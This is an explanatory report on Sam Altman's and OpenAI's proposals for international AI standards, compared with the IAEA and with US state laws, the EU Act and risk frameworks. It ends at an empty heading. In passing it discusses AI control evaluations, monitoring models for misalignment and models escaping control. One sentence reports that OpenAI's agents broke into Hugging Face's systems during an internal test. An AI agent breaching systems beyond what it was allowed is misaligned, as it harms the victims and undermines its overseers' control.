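# Sam Altman's proposals for international AI standards and the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency

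## What an international standard is and what exists for AI today

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has called since 2023 for international rules on the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 he asked the United Nations Security Council for common standards on testing what these systems can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them. He has cited nuclear energy, aviation and finance as models. The best known of these precedents is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. How far AI could follow any of them depends a good deal on the meaning of "standard", a word people use for several different things.

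The systems at issue are frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers arrive at those numbers by training. Computers run through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the data well, and further rounds then reward useful answers and completed tasks. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line: it takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step. Among the dangers that worry standards writers, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits the bodies that write standards in the United States.)

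Frontier AI models acquire their abilities through training, and developers find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards, when they can miss things. A bridge engineer, by contrast, starts with a required load and designs the bridge to carry it. This difference is one reason why so much of the discussion of AI standards concerns tests.

### Four jobs

People discussing "standards" tend to conflate four jobs. The first is writing the standard itself, an agreed written specification of what people must measure, do or show. The second is testing a given product against it. The third is verifying compliance, so that one party can confirm that another is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. The fourth is enforcing the standard, so that breaking it has consequences.

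Building codes show how different bodies can divide these tasks. In the United States, a private association, the International Code Council, writes a model code, which has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. A laboratory sets fire to a sample door and times how long it holds. A municipal inspector visits the site to check that the builder installed the door specified in the plans. If not, the city can withhold the occupancy permit. Nemko Digital, part of a testing business that hopes to do such work for AI, makes the same comparison. It argues that an architect's good intentions do not make a building compliant, and that other people can rely on the building only because someone qualified checked it against specific criteria.

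Testing a product is easy to confuse with verifying what a company does with it. A laboratory can test a door, but an inspector still has to check the builder's work. A reassuring test score for an AI model applies to one version with one set of safeguards. No test score can show whether the company then released that version with those safeguards switched on.

One body can also do several of these jobs at once. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national standards based on them. A call for "international standards" could therefore mean anything from ten governments agreeing only on how to run a test to an international inspectorate with the power to halt a training run. Nothing like that inspectorate exists for AI today.

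### From voluntary to binding

Standards professionals use "international standard" to mean a technical specification that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has adopted after a vote by national standards organisations. Following it is voluntary unless a law, treaty or contract makes it binding. Buyers write such standards into contracts, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

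At the middle level, a national or state law refers to the specification, either loosely or tightly. California's frontier AI law does so loosely. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing, among other things, how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The developer must explain what it does with standards, but this requirement does not oblige it to follow one.

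*States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a tighter link in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state agency may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal text instead, after which a breach of that text is a violation of state law. The provision covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents in California and New York, but extends to safety frameworks and audits in Illinois. Because guidance can qualify, a document that is optional under federal law could become enforceable in Illinois against any developer that chose to rely on it. The state laws allow for federal rules, but Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework by September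 2026. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November the industry group Chamber of Progress was pressing the incoming Congress to act.

The strongest kind of international standard is a treaty. It binds the states that ratify it, which must then bind their own companies through domestic law. The usual example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no capability tests for frontier models.

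Making a standard more binding does not ensure that anyone tests, verifies or enforces it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection body, while many voluntary product standards come with demanding tests. Assessing a proposal for AI therefore means asking both how binding it is and who would do the testing, verifying and enforcing.

### The institutes and their network

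An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The two most relevant to Altman's proposals are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI's proposals refer to the American body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was its name until the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration, which prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

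The center's main job is testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards, but its duties don't include enforcement. The center is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure US "dominance" of international standards in the field, which fits poorly with being a neutral partner in setting world standards.

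The agreements cover most of the leading American developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners, for testing both before and after a model's release, and OpenAI (2026) says it was among the first companies to sign with both the American and the British institutes. But a company can presumably withdraw from its agreement, and the American center is small. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reported in November 2026. At that time it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center still publishes on testing methods. NIST has a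 draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting a task.

In August 2026 the White House also completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework may still guide companies that have seen it, but nobody else can check whether they follow it. Later in September, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

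The institutes work together through a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus", with Britain as coordinator. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, is not a member.

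At a meeting in Seoul in mid-2026, the network presented its first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full ability in a test, keeping logs and making results comparable. The members also run joint tests. None of this obliges a developer or a government to do anything. In the American statement on the network, NIST (2026) promises in the same sentence to promote "gold-standard measurement science" and to advocate for US interests. Still, of everything that exists at the end of 2026, this network comes closest to the common testing methods that Altman asked for.

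### The standards committees and the Appia Foundation

The formal route to an international AI standard is through ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, writes standards that companies and regulators may adopt. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Independent firms, rather than ISO, carry out certification. OpenAI takes part in SC 42 and many other standards groups, which it lists in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

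Work aimed specifically at frontier AI is newer. In June 2026, according to ANSI, an American committee called INCITS invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing the "unique risks" of such systems. The process depends on consensus, which takes time, while the models change within months.

General standards do not specify what evidence an assessor would need to determine whether a particular system meets them. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June to fill this gap. Its thirteen initial members included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard, but not Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese developer. Appia plans two layers of specifications, one explaining what a requirement means in practice and the other how to assess it. Companies would be able to reuse evidence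 from their suppliers. For example, a bank that builds a loan service on an AI model could use the developer's evidence that the model meets the relevant criteria and have only its own part assessed.

Appia says its specifications are not standards, which it leaves to bodies such as ISO and the IEC, although Cooter (2026), in *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving*, notes that some may become standards in time. In terms of the four jobs, Appia writes the criteria that testers and verifiers would use, and leaves the testing and verifying to others. Enforcement would have to come from customers, insurers or regulators who demand the evidence. Another question is whether companies should draft the criteria for judging their own products. The foundation says it wants academics and governments on an advisory board, which would partly address this concern, depending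 on how much power the board has.

### The laws

The European Union has gone furthest toward binding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act states duties in broad terms, and a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 details these duties for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. Developers do most of the testing themselves and report on it, and the European Commission verifies compliance and enforces the Act.

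In the absence of a federal law, three US states have passed their own frontier AI safety laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three share a core template. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, enough for a developer to find it simplest to follow the template everywhere. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

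States can fine companies that violate these laws, but the fines are modest for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after amendments that cut the original maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Illinois has the same maximums as New York. The state attorney general brings the cases, and in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services shares responsibility for enforcement. That office can also write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

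All three laws leave much of the rule-writing to the companies. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defined a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the developer documents them. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems a fair defence of a first law, but two developers can each publish and follow a framework while meaning quite different things by an acceptable risk. A common standard would have to define acceptable risk for all developers, which no state law does.

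Verification is the least developed of the four jobs. The American and British institutes test AI systems, but only by agreement with the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore overstates the problem only somewhat when it says that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. Illinois will be the first state to require more. From 2028, large developers there must undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party, publish a summary and give the state the full report on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). For now, the standard for these audits is largely the developer's own framework.

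## What Altman and OpenAI have proposed

Altman made his first proposals in May 2023. On 16 May he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. Six days later he and fellow OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of Superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems far more capable than human experts. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

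The international authority they had in mind would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). It could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", and restrict how widely a company deployed a system. The founders thought tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. They also raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and countries could follow. The post did not explain why a reluctant government would admit inspectors.

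OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which came out that February, contains a milder version of the idea: companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

By 2025 Altman was warier of government. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". When another senator asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, he said it could help but he didn't think it was necessary. Prior approval is close to what Altman had asked the Senate for two years earlier. But Cruz's question was loaded, and a person can oppose prior approval for today's products while favouring inspectors for much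 more powerful systems.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's proposals relied mostly on AI developers themselves. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published that November, OpenAI first asked frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, share what they learn about new risks and find ways to ease the race between them. It suggested, for example, a common standard for "AI control evaluations", which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. OpenAI compared this to building codes and fire standards, but an agreement only among labs would have no outside inspector to enforce it.

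Altman invoked the IAEA again in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said the world may need something like it for international coordination on AI, and that such a body would have to respond quickly to changing circumstances. In 2023 he had written instead about inspection and restriction.

### The June blueprint for American law

On 2 June, OpenAI published its most detailed text of the year, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns only the United States. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that OpenAI's paper appeared a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. The paper was aimed mainly at Congress, which would have to act on most of its requests.

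The blueprint would have Congress turn the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law and override state laws that deal with the same frontier risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an independent auditor every year. Those that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences". OpenAI also wants the audits to follow common standards, so that an audit in one jurisdiction could count in another.

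A second set of requests concerns CAISI, the American testing center. Congress would first give it a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once it had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The evaluators would assess what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. They could recommend changes, but their job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model but would have to publish the findings and its response.

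If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that delays would discourage companies from releasing models in small steps and learning from each one. That is a fair worry about any slow regulator, but the clause puts all the risk of a weak agency on the public, and a center as small as CAISI would probably miss deadlines. To address this, the blueprint proposes building the agency first and adding the duties later, which works only if Congress keeps to that order.

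A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so examining it only at release can be too late. This matters most for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems drive the development of successively more capable AI systems. OpenAI describes RSI as potentially "the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade" and concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward it. The blueprint therefore adds periodic technical assessments inside the companies. Private organisations certified by CAISI would examine progress toward RSI, internal use of highly capable models, security, and the monitoring of models. The findings would go to CAISI, which would advise the government on whether further safeguards were needed.

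To penalise companies that avoid evaluation, the blueprint would bar federal agencies from running frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. A developer that wanted government customers would have a reason to cooperate even before any fine.

In a short discussion of international policy, OpenAI's blueprint calls for democratic nations to develop compatible frameworks, share information and coordinate their responses to serious incidents. It suggests that the network of AI safety institutes could, over time, help governments judge "whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That would be full verification, but the blueprint doesn't describe how the institutes would do it. OpenAI also asks for stronger export controls on advanced chips to protect America's lead in compute.

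### A forum led by the United States

In mid-May, a few weeks before the blueprint, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters in Washington that the United States could use its lead to build a global governance body. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared it to the IAEA and wanted countries around the world, "including China, potentially", to participate. Lehane suggested that one way to start was to connect CAISI with other countries' safety institutes. Unlike the IAEA, which is a treaty body with its own inspectors, these national institutes have no authority over anyone.

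Altman proposed a US-led forum for AI in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, after executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a G7 summit in Evian, France. The forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and protect them from commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing. His models were global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. He took them as evidence that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did while building up their nuclear arsenals.

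"Over the labs" is a strong phrase. Altman was describing companies, including his own, that cannot fully trust themselves to hold back while their competitors press on. To change that, an international body would have to be able to penalize a company that raced ahead, or at least assure each company that the others were holding back too. A forum for governments to talk would not be enough.

Altman also presented the forum as a way to spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies, so that people everywhere could "determine for themselves how best to use it". Nothing else in the texts comes closer to giving ordinary countries a reason to join.

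### September: mandatory rules and a brake

OpenAI's language became more urgent in September 2026. On 6 September, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on keeping increasingly capable systems aligned with human intentions. Pachocki recalls a night at the office in mid-2023, after the first promising results with models that reason step by step, when he and a colleague tried to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The essay includes a section on pacing recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's policy staff drew on it within days.

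Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out requests to four groups on 9 September:

- Congress should pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, covering the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier.
- The states should keep legislating until it did. Lehane endorsed four more California bills, two of which deal with the qualifications and independence of AI assessors and auditors.
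- Other frontier developers should join OpenAI in writing voluntary standards, starting with how to monitor models for misalignment, which is when a model pursues an objective in ways that violate what its developers or users intended.
- Governments should work toward compatible ways of measuring capabilities, managing risk and preserving human control, and of "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

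Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal. It was a reversal from Altman's answers to the Senate in 2025, but much less of one from the June blueprint, which already contained mandatory evaluations and penalties. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the California bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

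The request for shared rules on slowing and stopping AI development was a bigger step. The blueprint had asked for institutions to inform decisions about the pace of development, but left those decisions to later democratic processes. Lehane now wanted governments to agree on "shared safety bars" specifically for recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wanted developers to slow the growth of capabilities if they could not otherwise meet a bar.

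Lehane's September post also proposed broader incident reporting. OpenAI's June list of federal requirements had covered critical incidents with deployed models. Lehane wanted companies to also notify victims promptly when a model breached another organisation's security during development or testing and accessed protected systems or confidential information. He probably added this because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in July.

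### The standards paper of 21 September

OpenAI published its main international proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, two days before the Security Council met. The paper has two parts, one on a mechanism to connect national and international standards and one on common measurements and incident reporting. In a closing section, OpenAI argues that the United States should lead.

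The mechanism would build on the existing AI safety institutes. OpenAI named Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Compared with the official network, the list adds Germany and India and drops the European Union. Neither includes China. Standard-setting would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, in consultation with independent experts, academics, and developers of open and closed models.

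OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into its own law. It cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards while keeping their national authority.

If, for example, the institutes agreed on a test for how much of a company's research its AI systems do without human direction, CAISI and its partners would publish the method. Japan might then write it into a regulation, Britain might use it in voluntary agreements with developers, and a third country might ignore it. All three could interpret the test's results the same way, which would be useful, but developers would have no new obligation until a government created one.

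The second part concerns what to measure and report. The standards could cover three areas:

- **Automated research.** Developers would measure progress relevant to RSI, and how much research AI systems do autonomously inside a company.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would specify, among other things, which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review.
- **Incidents.** Countries would classify, track and report them with common levels of severity. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*, that the aim was to cover incidents in test settings before deployment as well as those in the real world.

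Most of this would be new. The institutes already compare tests of what a model can do, but OpenAI proposes to measure what happens inside the company that builds it. Only the company has that information now, so the measurements would depend on its records unless outsiders could check them.

OpenAI also has an interest in how a standard defines fully autonomous RSI. Its paper repeats a position from Lehane's post, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI unless it can be done safely. Yet the first of the three company goals at the top of the paper is to build "an automated AI researcher" and work with it on the alignment problem, while finding ways to keep people in the loop. The two are consistent as long as people can tell supervised automation from the fully autonomous kind, but there is no accepted measure for doing so yet. OpenAI is proposing to help define the limit that it is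 closest to reaching, which is a good reason both to want the standard and to involve people outside the company when the institutes write it.

### The Security Council briefing

France convened the UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September, its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman spoke after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and largely agreed with him, but named two main dangers instead of Bengio's three. One was that people lose control of the future to AI, and the other was that AI concentrates power in too few hands. Altman also cited OpenAI's announcement that month that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

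Altman asked governments for common standards on testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He wanted the standards to support both open and closed developers and to avoid locking in the companies that already lead. He also called for "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share those reports.

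He proposed a stricter standard for the companies, arguing that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable and that a developer should not train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. This puts the decisive check before training, whereas the June blueprint had put it at release. The case is also much harder to make at that stage, because the model doesn't exist yet.

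Altman told the Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised that it would do so again. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar commitment by video, and Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) describes both men as calling for restraint in development. ABC News observed that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to "pace the frontier". A company can release a model and still have slowed down, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has, and a promise they cannot check gives a competitor little reason to slow down too.

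### The texts compared

The table sets the 2023 post beside the four most specific texts of 2026.

| Text | Who leads | What to measure | Who inspects | Who can stop a model | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance of Superintelligence*, May 2023 | An international authority | Capability, compute, energy use | The authority | The authority, by restricting deployment | Not addressed |
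| OpenAI's blueprint, 2 June 2026 | US Congress and CAISI | Severe risks, safeguards, progress toward RSI | CAISI, auditors and certified private assessors | The developer | Shared information and methods, for democratic partners |
| Lehane's post, 9 September | Congress at home, then the US abroad | Capabilities, misalignment, progress toward RSI | Independent assessors | The developer for now, under shared rules later | Compatible rules; greater trust in AI |
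| OpenAI's standards paper, 21 September | The US, through CAISI | Capabilities, automated research, oversight, incidents | Left to national governments | Left to national governments | Comparable results and incident reports |
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | Governments, through democratic processes | Capabilities, risks, human oversight | Countries verify compliance, by means still open | The developer, by not training without a strong case | Comparable evidence and warning of incidents |

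Altman's and OpenAI's proposals have changed most on the power to stop a model. In 2023 Altman and his colleagues wanted to give that power to an international body. In June 2026 OpenAI would not give it even to an American one. In September the company asked for shared rules on when to stop but ruled out any requirement for approval.

These positions can fit together. Congress could write a safety bar into law and punish a company that trained a model past it, without CAISI approving each release, just as a speed limit binds drivers without anyone approving each journey. This would also fit OpenAI's statement in the blueprint that a strong system needs several sources of expertise and should not depend on a single gatekeeper. But punishment after the fact suits speeding better than a risk that Altman himself calls catastrophic. Someone also has to declare that a developer has reached the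 bar. If the developer does so itself, the arrangement is roughly the one that exists today, in which OpenAI uses its own preparedness framework to decide when to stop. On 30 November the company went further and proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, although *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company left the exact threshold open.

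OpenAI's 2026 texts consistently call for American leadership, but they differ on which countries would take part. Lehane spoke in May of a body that China might join. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* instead describes cooperation among "democracies and like-minded nations", and the June blueprint pairs international coordination with tighter controls on chips. The two approaches could be combined, with allied institutes developing the methods first and China joining later. That order would do little harm to common tests, but it would seriously weaken a rule on slowing down, because developers who followed the rule would lose ground to those outside it. The United States may also not want to lead. The day before Altman's briefing, President Trump told the United Nations that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

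OpenAI has said least about what members would gain. The nuclear regime promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The September proposals mostly offer test results that countries can compare and early notice of incidents. This information is much less useful to a government without an AI institute to interpret it. It may still be enough for the US and China, the two countries that matter most. Curi reports that on the weekend before OpenAI's paper came out, the US Treasury secretary and China's vice premier discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

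## Assessing risk and deciding how much is acceptable

Before a developer can make the strong case for safety that Altman described to the Security Council, someone has to estimate how much risk a model carries and decide whether people should accept it. Testers and engineers can help with the estimate, but better tests won't settle the decision, because it involves weighing some people's benefits against other people's losses.

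Risk assessors in older industries use several terms that also apply to AI. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's ability to break into computers. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to a particular harm over a stated period, and severity is how bad that harm would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people would face without it.

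### Help with a cyberattack, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The assessor first writes down a path from the model to the harm. A criminal gang wants to extort money from hospitals. It gets the model to find an unknown flaw in the hospitals' software, write a program that exploits the flaw, spread through the network, and lock the patient records. The assessor then tests whether the model can do each step. If the model reliably fails at a step that the gang can't do either, the gang can't use this path to cause the harm.

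If the model passes every test, the assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of attacks. Suppose twenty gangs try in a year and, with unrestricted help, one in ten succeeds, making two successful attacks a year. Each costs $500 million and delays treatment for enough patients that some die. The assessor should list the deaths separately, since putting a dollar value on them is a moral choice.

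As safeguards, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, watches for suspicious accounts and checks the identity of customers who want its full cyber abilities. If these measures stop nine attacks in ten, the residual risk is 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If the same gangs would have carried out 0.1 successful attacks a year with other tools, the model's marginal risk is the remaining 0.1, or about $50 million a year in expected damage, plus the expected deaths.

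In practice, most of these figures would be guesses. Criminals adapt, and the "nine in ten" figure comes from testers who may be less persistent than a gang with money at stake. An honest assessment would therefore report the residual risk as a range. If the true share of attacks stopped could be anywhere from half to 99%, the range runs from one attack a year to one every fifty years.

The arithmetic also doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking for a model that could help hospitals find the same flaws first. Altman thinks harms of this size are worth accepting. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a Politico podcast in October that he would not give up the benefits of AI for a world with no major hacks or scams, because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with it. He may be right about the overall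 balance, but it doesn't show who bears the losses, and the patients in the locked hospital did not agree to the trade.

Marginal risk is especially easy to misuse. If a rival releases an open-weight model that gives gangs the same help with no safeguards, the first developer's marginal risk drops to almost nothing, even though hospitals are in more danger than before. Any developer could then argue for relaxing its own safeguards.

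### Three documents and where they disagree

Many leading developers have written policies for these decisions. METR, a research group that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, counts twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company applied to its models in the summer of 2026, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

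OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

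Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, including the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The framework doesn't specify how unlikely severe harm must be for the safeguards to be sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards give no level of assurance. That seems right about the wording, although a vague commitment can still bind a company whose staff take it seriously.

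OpenAI's approach to marginal risk is more careful than the argument about rivals alone. It tracks a risk only if people could not already cause the harm with the tools of, for example, 2021, so a dangerous ability can still count even if AI has since made it common. But a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The least careful company can therefore lead others to lower their safeguards towards its own level, though not below it.

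The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a more formal procedure. A company that signs it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, define risk tiers in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company sets the tiers itself and may give the estimate in words instead of numbers.

California's SB 53 does set numerical thresholds, but only for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control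 of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers these risks, but the law does not forbid them from releasing a model that poses one.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no figure | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
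| Cyberattacks covered | Highly automated attacks, whoever directs them | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Test of likelihood | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | The company's own tiers and safety margin | "Foreseeable and material" |
| If the risk is too high | No release; for a Critical model, no further development | The company does not proceed | Disclosure, with no ban |

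These differences could produce opposite verdicts on the same model. If an agent could break into factory control systems and wreck $5 billion worth of machinery without human supervision, California would count that as a catastrophic risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, the agent would probably be rated High, but its safeguards would only need to prevent harm many times larger, so it could pass with the $5 billion risk still in place. If a gang instead directed the same model at every step and did $300 billion in damage, OpenAI's definition would easily cover it, but California's arguably wouldn't, because people were supervising the attack.

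Another gap concerns manipulation, such as covert persuasion on a very large scale. The EU code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it didn't fit the criteria, and handles it through other policies. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company's practices fit the European and Californian rules, includes risk tiers for manipulation. A company can therefore hold one model to two lists of dangers. A large developer can manage this, but a common standard ought to remove such differences.

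### Is any level of catastrophic risk acceptable?

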